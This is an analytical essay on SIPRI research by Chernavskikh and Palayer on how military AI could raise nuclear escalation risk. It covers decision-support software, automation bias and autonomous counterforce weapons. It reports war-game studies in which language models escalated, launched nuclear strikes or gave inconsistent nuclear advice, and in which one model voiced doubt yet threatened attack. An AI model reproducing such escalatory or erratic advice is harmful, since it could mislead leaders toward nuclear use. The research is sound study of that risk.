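# Jules Palayer's 2024–25 work on governing AI and nuclear weapons

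## Palayer's work and the ways AI can affect nuclear risk

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that artificial intelligence (AI) can raise the risk of nuclear war even when armed forces keep it out of their nuclear weapon systems. AI used in conventional war can shorten the time leaders have to decide, bias the advice they receive, or threaten the weapons they count on for retaliation. All nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are modernizing their nuclear forces while investing in military AI. Just over half have said explicitly that humans will keep control of decisions on nuclear use, but if Chernavskikh and Palayer are right, that promise addresses only part of the danger.

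Palayer is a researcher in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and disarmament. He works mainly on regulating AI and on responsible innovation, according to his SIPRI profile, and taught security studies at Leiden University before joining SIPRI. Chernavskikh comes from the institute's programme on weapons of mass destruction.

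Their joint paper is the only work on nuclear weapons under Palayer's name in SIPRI's list of AI publications. He also wrote *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025) with Vincent Boulanin and Charles Ovink, which presents responsible innovation as a way to reduce those risks. He co-wrote the SIPRI Yearbook's chapters on AI and international security with Laura Bruun in 2024 and with Bruun and Boulanin in 2025. Colleagues wrote the institute's other papers on AI and nuclear weapons without him, including two on governance from March and October 2025. Fei Su and colleagues thank him for comments on drafts of the October paper, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025).

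The central claim has roots in earlier SIPRI work. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) studied how AI might unsettle relations between nuclear-armed states. In its press release on the report, SIPRI warned that strategic relations could suffer even before any state developed or deployed AI for nuclear purposes. Chernavskikh and Palayer examine how non-nuclear uses of AI could lead to nuclear war in practice.

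### How a conventional war becomes nuclear

Chernavskikh and Palayer use "nuclear escalation" to mean that a conventional conflict grows past a threshold that at least one party regards as critical and ends in the use of nuclear weapons. They divide it into the usual three kinds. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. For example, a government that is losing a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon to force its enemy to stop. Escalation is inadvertent when a state does not foresee that its action will cross a rival's threshold, such as when a conventional air strike happens to disable part of the rival's nuclear deterrent. It is accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorized act, such as a launch in response to a malfunctioning warning system.

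The risk of deliberate escalation depends heavily on strategic stability, which scholars usually define as a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, define it similarly, as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. These incentives depend on what leaders believe. A state that thinks a nuclear attack is imminent may see a strike on the attacker's nuclear forces as its best option, even if no attack is coming. Nuclear war could also start by accident, without any incentive to strike first, so it could happen between two states that meet either definition. AI could increase both risks, by changing what a state expects to gain from striking first or by introducing errors.

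The threshold differs from state to state, partly because of declared doctrine. China says it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, a policy called no-first-use, while Russia and the United States reserve the option of using them first against a broad range of threats, including some non-nuclear ones. India also declares no-first-use, but Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that it keeps the right to answer a major biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons. These are only declarations, and Chernavskikh and Palayer say only that a no-first-use state may be less inclined to escalate. They say the threshold also depends on the structure of a state's forces, its command arrangements and how ready its weapons are to fire.

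Because of alliances, an attack on a state without nuclear weapons can draw in one that has them. NATO members without nuclear weapons rely on those of their allies, as Belarus relies on Russia's. A conflict with more theatres and participants also gives everyone more to misread.

Proximity can both lower and raise the risk of nuclear war between two states, and India and Pakistan are the standard example. A government may hesitate to use nuclear weapons on a neighbour because the fallout could drift back over its own territory. But a neighbour's missiles also arrive quickly, which leaves the side that thinks it is under attack very little time to check the warning before deciding whether to retaliate. A few minutes gained or lost through software would matter more between neighbours than between states an ocean apart.

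### Where AI could enter

Chernavskikh and Palayer identify three areas in which military AI could add to these risks: nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the platforms that deliver nuclear weapons, and non-nuclear military applications. NC3 means the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack and carry decisions and orders on nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer examine only the non-nuclear applications.

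Their example of a delivery platform is Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed Russian underwater vehicle that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. In *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Chernavskikh (2024) notes that President Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that Poseidon was about to complete testing. Chernavskikh lists other signs of interest from that period. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, urged his engineers to build AI into nuclear torpedoes and other underwater drones, and the United States began producing the B-21, a nuclear-capable bomber that can fly with or without a crew.

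### AI inside nuclear command

Automation in nuclear command dates from the cold war. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the US command system alone consists of some 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. In early warning, satellites and radars detect a launch, software identifies it and calculates the missile's trajectory, and human operators check the result. Chernavskikh classes this software as rule-based AI, meaning that a developer wrote each rule, so the output is predictable and an operator can trace it. But it is rigid, so someone must keep rewriting the rules as circumstances change.

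Machine learning programs instead find statistical patterns in large sets of examples and apply them to new data, which suits them to recognizing objects in images, picking out a submarine's sound, or combining reports from many sensors. Chernavskikh describes states exploring such uses around their nuclear forces. India, for instance, planned 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, and the United States was studying AI for tracking hypersonic missiles. Better surveillance could also help a state find an enemy's missile silos, aircraft and mobile launchers. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, US Air Force and Space Force officers hope that AI will speed up command decisions and deliver orders quickly and securely, but they insist that a machine alone will never decide on nuclear use.

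Chernavskikh gives several reasons to expect slow adoption:

- **Reliability.** Models can produce false statements with confidence or misidentify an object in an image. In early warning, that could mean a false report of an attack.
- **Opacity.** A model with billions of parameters gives its users little means of tracing how it reached an answer. Operators who distrust it may ignore correct intelligence, while operators who trust it too much may escalate without a second check.
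- **Security.** An adversary can corrupt the data on which a model trains, or feed it deceptive inputs once it is in use.
- **Data and old equipment.** Few real nuclear crises exist to learn from, secrecy restricts access to what records there are, and states are often deliberately vague about their red lines. Fitting new models into ageing military systems would also require extensive changes to those systems.
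- **Resources.** Advanced chips come from a supply chain that the United States and its allies dominate. This is a particular problem for Russia.

At the end of 2026, models are much better than when Chernavskikh wrote, and his evidence cannot show how often a current one would err on missile-warning data or how well an operator could follow its reasoning. Some of his supporting evidence has plainly aged. He quotes Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2023 that most commercial systems built on language models were not yet mature enough to meet her department's principles. By December 2024, Saalman reports, the department was launching pilots to spread generative AI across 15 kinds of military and administrative work, including command and control. Access to good models is also less of an obstacle for China than it was, since its armed forces already use the Chinese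 model DeepSeek for non-combat support.

The obstacles outside the model have been more persistent. Better software cannot supply a record of nuclear wars that never took place, and a more capable model does not make old command equipment easier to modify. The Federation of American Scientists (2025), a think tank, judged that US NC3 was not ready for rapid adoption of AI and found no government guidance to manage or constrain it.

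Saalman's survey of actual AI integration is the fullest public one, and covers China, India and the United States. She uses official documents where they exist and otherwise technical, media and industry reports. Some of her entries rest on contracts or official statements, while others are systems that only seem likely candidates for AI. The table separates the two.

| State | Reported programmes, contracts or statements | Possible or likely uses, according to Saalman |
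|---|---|---|
| China | Image recognition on the Jilin-1 satellite; a contract for AI-based early warning of cyber threats; research on predicting the course of hypersonic weapons | Guidance for the DF-26 missile; decision aids on H-6N and H-20 bombers |
| India | AI in the production of Agni and Prithvi missiles; faster image processing on nuclear-capable Rafale jets | Control and monitoring systems on nuclear-powered and other warships |
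| United States | Modelling and monitoring of the warhead stockpile; plans for AI-driven sensor pods on the B-52H bomber | Radio receivers, terminals and other NC3 equipment; the B-2A bomber |

The better-documented entries concern production, maintenance, images and sensors. None describes a machine-learning system advising a leader on whether to launch. This is weak evidence that no such system exists, because states keep so much of this work secret. India's defence ministry issued a long report on military AI in 2022 that does not contain the word "nuclear". The United States publishes far more, which may partly explain its prominence in the survey. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the US command responsible for nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, with a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's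 decision on nuclear use.

More recent accounts point to slow movement. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear applications are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still describes US early warning as semi-automated and says AI could improve how warnings are processed and presented. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sounds more alarmed in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), which argues that integration has begun without the safeguards to manage it. Both judgements can be true, because a low priority gives a state time to write rules but does not ensure that it will.

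### Entanglement

AI in conventional forces can affect nuclear risk because conventional and nuclear forces often share launchers, sensors, command systems or other support, which specialists call entanglement. US early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and their data can activate missile defences. In a conventional war, an enemy might want to blind the satellites only to get its conventional missiles past those defences. The United States would also lose part of its warning of nuclear attack, and would have to guess whether the enemy had intended that.

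Russia's ground-launched Iskander system creates a similar doubt. It fires short-range ballistic and cruise missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so an opponent who sees a launcher move, or bombs one, may not know which kind it is carrying.

The case where AI plays the most direct part is hypothetical. Chernavskikh and Palayer imagine a state that uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system serving both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may want only an advantage in the conventional fighting. But the victim sees a system its nuclear forces depend on begin to fail and responds as if its deterrent were under attack, which would be inadvertent escalation.

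All of these cases could arise without AI. Satellites served two purposes long before machine learning, and human hackers can attack them. According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, AI leads both sides to believe that an attack would be more likely to succeed. Even if they are wrong about the software, an attacker who trusts it may attempt an operation that once looked hopeless, and a defender who fears it may take a limited intrusion for the start of a larger attack.

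Chernavskikh and Palayer begin by asking whether AI creates new risks, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of escalation altogether. On entanglement, their evidence supports the more modest claim that AI worsens an existing risk. They cite no incident in which AI led one state to mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. Saalman took a similar view in SIPRI's 2020 press release, calling AI technologies "enablers" that were unlikely to be the trigger for nuclear use.

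Even so, the non-nuclear route is worth studying separately because the caution that slows AI in nuclear command constrains conventional forces much less. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and operations, and has already used it to support intelligence work and planning for operations in Iran. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, also argues that fear of a machine launching nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. Chernavskikh and Palayer concentrate on two such threats: software that advises commanders in a crisis, and autonomy in conventional weapons that could find and destroy an adversary's nuclear forces.

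## AI advice to military decision makers in a crisis

Chernavskikh and Palayer's first argument concerns decision-support systems, software that describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a human decision maker. They argue that commanders and political leaders increasingly rely on such software to understand a conflict, so its output shapes what they believe about the enemy. They expect some of that output to be wrong, and the errors to be hard for users to spot and hard to challenge when time is short. In their account, a human still makes every decision but has less opportunity to exercise judgement, and between nuclear-armed states a misjudgement can lead to nuclear war.

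The open questions are how bad the advice would be and how readily people would follow it. Researchers have tested both, though separately.

### How software shapes a decision

Descriptive systems organize data from sensors, databases and public sources into a picture of the battlefield. Predictive systems look for patterns in the data to anticipate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems recommend courses of action. Armed forces already use such tools in war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe Ukrainian systems that combine battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations. They also cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

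Chernavskikh and Palayer think an AI system can influence a commander through how it describes a situation, even without recommending an action. Screen layout, report format or word choice can lead a reader to an escalatory conclusion that was not in the software's output. Operators may also overestimate what a system can do when it converses fluently in ordinary language.

Errors in AI advice are hard to catch because machine-learning systems are brittle and opaque. They can perform well on familiar cases and fail abruptly on unfamiliar ones. Because they are opaque, a commander may have no sign that a case is unfamiliar to the system and no way to check its reasoning.

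Human decision makers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without critical scrutiny. The problem predates modern AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot air-defence missile, which killed three people. The automated identification system made errors, which went uncorrected because the organization habitually defaulted to automated settings. Transparency alone would not solve this problem, because even users who fully understand a system may lack the time to assess its output or may face data too complex to check.

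Speed makes these problems worse, because if both sides use software to find targets and plan attacks faster, each has less time to work out what the other is doing. The AI Frontiers commentary notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas raised. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous options came up in the first frantic days, and leaders had time to drop them.

### An invented crisis

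Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours are fighting a limited conventional war over a border province. On the fourth day, the northern state's descriptive software combines satellite images with radio intercepts and reports that southern missile launchers have left their base. The launchers can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, so the software labels them "nuclear-capable, dispersing". The label is accurate, but the display does not connect the move to the northern bombing of a depot near the base the night before, which gave the southern army an ordinary reason to move the launchers.

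In the past wars and exercises used to train the predictive software, units moving in this way often fired within a day, so it puts the chance of a missile attack at 70 per cent. None of those examples involved a nuclear-armed state under bombardment, so the figure is little better than a guess, but it looks as precise as the other numbers on the screen. The prescriptive software then ranks the options by expected military effect and puts a conventional strike on the launchers first, to begin within 40 minutes, before they can be hidden. The commander has followed its suggestions successfully for three days and approves the strike.

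Leaders in the southern capital see an attack on part of their nuclear force and have to judge whether more attacks will follow. The northern president has not even thought about using nuclear weapons, let alone consulted an AI system about them.

The southern state's next move depends partly on how it organizes its nuclear force. Under a launch-on-warning posture, nuclear forces can launch when sensors detect an attack, before it lands. Chernavskikh and Palayer give Russia and the United States as examples, and in both countries one leader can order a nuclear strike alone. If the southern state worked this way, one person might have minutes to interpret the next warning, perhaps with the help of similar software.

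China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. This makes a launch take longer, which leaves time for another satellite pass or a telephone call. If several people must authorize a launch, any of them can object. A state can have one of these safeguards without the other. In France, the president can order a strike alone, but the country has no launch-on-warning policy or capability.

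Both safeguards have limits. A government that fears for its arsenal may bring warheads and launchers together early in a crisis, and lose the extra time when it most needs it. Committee members who all read the same faulty assessment may agree on the same mistake. Which states require collective authorization is also unclear. Chernavskikh and Palayer say China may require it, whereas AI Frontiers says that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, can authorize a launch there.

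### Puzzles, mysteries and Petrov

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect software to do better on puzzles than on mysteries. A puzzle has an answer that enough data will reveal. For example, the laws of physics determine where a ballistic missile will land. A mystery depends on what people think, such as what an adversary intends or how much it will endure, and observers can only infer this from behaviour. In the invented crisis, the software solved the puzzle of where the launchers were, but the reason they had moved was a mystery. Deterrence depends on reading intentions, so many of the most important questions in a nuclear crisis are mysteries.

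Their example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to report a warning of nuclear attack that turned out to be false. They write that AI cannot, "at least for now", exercise doubt, recognize norms such as the taboo on using nuclear weapons, or intuitively weigh the moral and strategic consequences of escalation.

Petrov's decision shows that human doubt can prevent a disaster, but it is a single case from nuclear early warning rather than conventional war. Kahn and colleagues recall a contrasting case, in which people under extreme stress overruled a machine that was right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting the output of their Aegis combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

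### War games with language models

Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 study as evidence that AI may escalate more readily than people. They say that language models in the study often chose more escalatory options than human participants, but the study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, had no human participants. In each simulation, eight AI agents using the same model each governed a fictional nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Rivera and colleagues do remark that most of the models de-escalated less than people usually do in similar games, but they rely on earlier research for how people behave.

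They tested five models in three scenarios, and all five showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps. Among the models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike, and nuclear actions made up at most 0.21 per cent of the total for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The rate was about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

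In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with people. They presented 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, with a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the US president over two rounds, choosing from 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams.

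The results give the claim only mixed support. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. In the first round, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But after a restrained first round, the probability of turning aggressive in the second was 65 per cent for expert teams, 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. The models also made much the same choices whether they were simulating teams of "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths".

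These models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer ones, with far more violent results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear launch. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

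Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser option, but the game's random accidents, which replace a player's move with a more escalatory one, turned it into full strategic war. Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

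A war game of this kind is a poor guide to how often a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. The models played as leaders trying to win rather than as advisers. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and one leader was instructed to be unpredictable. Payne describes the scenarios as "deliberately artificial".

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested AI models in a role closer to that of an adviser. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 76 escalation scenarios, with different nuclear-armed states as the decision maker, and asked each question five times. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. They recommended threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

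The figures of 95 per cent of games and 2 per cent of answers conflict less than they seem to, because either player in a game can go nuclear on any of a dozen or more turns, while each of Jensen and colleagues' questions offers only one chance. The models and instructions also differed. Each figure mostly reflects the design of its test rather than a general rate at which AI chooses nuclear war.

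The inconsistency of the models' answers is the finding that best supports Chernavskikh and Palayer. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Two staff officers who asked the same system the same question could therefore bring their commander opposite advice. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points, but had no significant effect on most of the models.

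The state receiving the advice made a larger difference. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because some states' real doctrines threaten early nuclear use. They also have no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more consistent or more restrained. A military system with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave differently from the general-purpose models in these tests.

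### Doubt and the nuclear taboo in 2026

The statement that AI cannot exercise doubt or recognize the nuclear taboo is no longer literally true. In one of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but it threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn.

Models can also express the taboo explicitly. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models refused to launch, citing the harm to millions of civilians or the damage to international norms. But this restraint could depend on the language used. When its side was dominant, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of trials when it reasoned in English and in none when it reasoned in Japanese.

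The models of 2026 can express doubt and explain the norm, but their choices do not reliably reflect either. This may make them harder for a user to handle than systems without these abilities, because an assessment that includes doubts sounds careful, and a commander may trust its recommendation more as a result.

Payne's games also give some evidence about mysteries. The models often forecast an opponent's next move well from its past behaviour, until circumstances changed. In two games with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats just before GPT-5.2 launched the nuclear attack that ended the game. The models were predicting other models, which may be easier or harder to predict than a human leader. But an intelligence system would also rely on past behaviour in a real crisis, and a government that believes it is about to lose a war may stop behaving as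 it did before.

### Do people follow the machine?

The best experimental evidence on military users suggests that they resist advice more often than they defer to it. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

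On tasks where respondents could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjustment for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of trials.

This counts against the idea that officers simply follow a machine's advice, but it does not settle what would happen in a crisis. The cadets had formed their own view before they received the advice, which a commander whose whole picture of the battlefield comes from software could not do. The task was also a puzzle with the answer in plain sight. And cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated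 trust, but the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the description had no bearing on its accuracy.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, so better software may not reduce these errors. In an earlier survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while over-reliance was greatest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. If political leaders know a little about AI, their officers' training will not fully protect the leaders from over-relying on it.

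### Would leaders really rely on AI?

The AI Frontiers commentary objects that leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or to follow its advice against their instincts. It cites a study of more than 9,000 requests by China's armed forces for AI proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that humans will stay in control, by Jensen and colleagues' count.

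Chernavskikh and Palayer's claim is about non-nuclear tools, so all of this may be true without contradicting it. The president in the hypothetical crisis delegated no decisions. Even a confident leader relies on other people's account of where the missiles are and why they moved, and software increasingly helps to write that account. The commentary also lists miscalculation and shorter decision times among the ways AI makes nuclear war more likely, so it disagrees with Chernavskikh and Palayer less than it first appears to. It notes that neither the decision to fight Iran nor the use of AI in that war has been linked to the fears about AI and nuclear decisions. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war could not test what happens when the side under attack has them.

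A stronger objection is that AI advice could be better than what leaders have now. Christopher Ford, a former senior US arms control official, makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). After a warning of nuclear attack, a US president might have a few minutes and a short list of pre-planned options. Software could help design other options, such as ones that spare certain targets, and estimate how many civilians each would kill. Ford grants that experienced advisers with hours or days to work might do better, but the president would have neither the advisers nor the time.

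Ford is right to compare AI with the existing system rather than with an ideal one. But the benefit would be better use of the same few minutes, and Ford does not claim that AI would provide more. Faster analysis could give a leader more time to think, but only if the armed forces did not use the time saved to act sooner. The AI would also have to work the first time, in conditions that nobody has experienced.

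Ford's hopes concern nuclear command. Ford largely shares Chernavskikh and Palayer's worry about conventional war, and thinks the danger is greater there. Software that armed forces train to win battles may recommend destroying a headquarters that also controls nuclear weapons, and Ford doubts that anyone knows how to train it to manage escalation at the same time. People could catch the mistake if they had time to look. According to one report that Ford quotes, an operator using Project Maven can approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it.

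## Autonomous conventional weapons and the survival of nuclear forces

A state deters nuclear attack by keeping a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer's second argument is that AI can help conventional forces find and destroy the weapons a rival needs to retaliate, and that a government fearing such an attack may use its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

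### From better sensors to a first strike

The argument begins with counterforce, which means attacking an adversary's military forces, including its nuclear forces. Long-range missiles, drones and surveillance aircraft already have some counterforce potential. AI can increase it by searching images and signals for targets, guiding missiles, and keeping uncrewed craft on task when the enemy jams their link to operators.

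Many nuclear weapons survive because they are hard to find. A mobile missile launcher is a large truck that can drive away in the time between a satellite photographing it and a weapon arriving. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the argument of political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that technology could close that gap. They assume that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes, while drones and other aircraft watch from a distance. In their view, an attacker could then follow launchers in real time even if the crews used concealment and deception. Other analysts expect networks of uncrewed vessels and aircraft to threaten missile submarines in a similar way. Nuclear forces also depend on command sites, because a surviving missile is useless if no order reaches it.

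Chernavskikh and Palayer expect this to affect both sides in a crisis. The state whose forces look exposed would be under pressure to act first, possibly with nuclear weapons. Its adversary may grow bolder and use conventional weapons against nuclear forces it would once have left alone. Trinkunas and Lin also think that technologies create an incentive for pre-emption when they can do what only nuclear weapons once could.

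The argument is weakest in moving from vulnerability to first use. A state that fears losing its missiles does not save itself by firing them at a rival that can still retaliate. Firing early could make sense only to a leader who expects a devastating attack anyway or is gambling on ending the war. The same leader could instead disperse the launchers, send submarines to sea or raise the alert level. These responses are more likely, but an adversary may mistake them for preparations to attack.

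### Fear of a capability that may not exist

The technology does not have to work for any of this to happen. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, argues that a new capability affects escalation only insofar as it changes states' beliefs about how their adversaries would perform in battle. A government cannot test its rival's tracking software, so it has to judge it from budgets, exercises and public claims. It also cannot easily tell a drone network meant to hunt conventional missile launchers from one meant to hunt nuclear ones.

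Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a technology's perceived and actual effectiveness often differ. Both sides could also underrate the sensors, in which case a crisis may stay calm even though the weapons are exposed.

Horowitz expects the states most confident in their second-strike forces to take the fewest dangerous risks with AI. A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack has more reason to automate. Su and colleagues describe how states that fear missing a fast, stealthy precision attack could automate their warning systems further, and how states that fear for their deterrent could adopt launch-on-warning. A threat from conventional weapons could therefore bring software errors and shorter decision times into nuclear command.

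In the longer term, Chernavskikh and Palayer expect threatened states to enlarge and diversify their arsenals and to widen the conditions under which they would use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues define an incentive to build up nuclear forces as a loss of strategic stability. But a build-up can also reduce the incentive to strike first, because more launchers of more kinds make a disarming strike harder. That should calm a crisis, even if the rival responds by building up too.

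Widening the conditions for nuclear use may deter some attacks, but it does not physically protect launchers, and it leaves an adversary less sure what would trigger nuclear use. According to Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, North Korea adopted a pre-emptive doctrine in 2022. It covers attacks on states without nuclear weapons that act "in collusion" with a nuclear-armed one. Wan attributes the change to perceived aggression from South Korea and the United States, and does not mention AI as a cause.

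### Ukrainian drones and Russian bombers

Chernavskikh and Palayer's most concrete case is Russia, which revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The revision put more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" as grounds for nuclear use and explicitly included uncrewed aircraft alongside missiles and crewed aircraft. Chernavskikh and Palayer link this to Russian concern about drone incursions during the war in Ukraine. They add that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar.

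They say these strikes underscored the change in doctrine, and the dates don't support a stronger claim. Ukrainian drones hit early-warning radars in May 2024, before the revision. But the cited attack on a bomber base near Engels came in March 2025 and Operation Spider Web in June 2025, too late to have prompted the revision.

Spider Web did the most damage to nuclear-capable forces. In this covert operation, Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia with 117 drones that reportedly cost at most a few thousand dollars each. Wan cites an estimate of $7 billion in damage and says 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could carry nuclear weapons, though that count comes from an article on Pravda.ru. Ukraine appeared to be targeting the aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles in the war, so this was a case of entanglement.

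AI's role in the operation is much less clear than the damage. Wan says only that the drones were "trained through artificial intelligence". That training may have helped them recognize or hit an aircraft, but the bombers were standing at known airfields, so software did not have to find them. The operation showed that cheap drones can destroy nuclear delivery systems parked in the open, but it did not test whether AI can track a missile launcher through a forest or a submarine across an ocean.

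Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but Wan found no such demands among officials, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The attack resembled those the revised doctrine describes, since it involved drones and came from a non-nuclear state with nuclear-armed supporters. Russia's restraint suggests that the new wording does not make nuclear use automatic.

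The raid is weaker evidence about a war between nuclear-armed states. Ukraine could not follow it with a nuclear attack, and Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines. If a nuclear-armed enemy had destroyed the same bombers, Russian leaders might have seen the raid as the start of an attempt to disarm Russia.

### China's build-up

China is an example of the longer-term effect. Chernavskikh and Palayer think its nuclear build-up is "probably" due in part to concern that advanced US conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous, threaten its deterrent. The qualification matters because the build-up predates much of the recent progress in AI. The US think tank CNAS (2022) was already projecting that China would have between 490 and about 1,250 warheads by 2030, based on a US Defense Department estimate in the low 200s for 2020 and a *Bulletin of the Atomic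 Scientists* estimate of 350 for 2021. AI is therefore more plausible as a reason for China to continue the build-up than as its original cause.

China and India may now occasionally mount a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). This would weaken the safeguard of storing them separately. SIPRI also expects the world's total, an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, to rise in the coming years after a long decline. It lists advances in weapon technology among several growing nuclear dangers, along with the breakdown of arms control and geopolitical tension, but does not single out AI.

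### Why the number of launchers matters

Chernavskikh and Palayer caution that, even with AI, an attacker would need a great deal of conventional or nuclear firepower to destroy submarines, silo fields and several airbases. They expect key parts of technologically advanced states' forces to remain survivable in the near term. Smaller and less diverse forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

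A simple calculation with invented odds illustrates the difference. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, and the outcome for one does not affect the others. The chance of destroying all of them is then the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of the number of launchers.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Average number surviving |
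|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | about 0.2% | 6 |
| 60 | 99% | about 55% | 0.6 |
| 400 | 90% | practically zero | 40 |
| 400 | 99% | about 2% | 4 |

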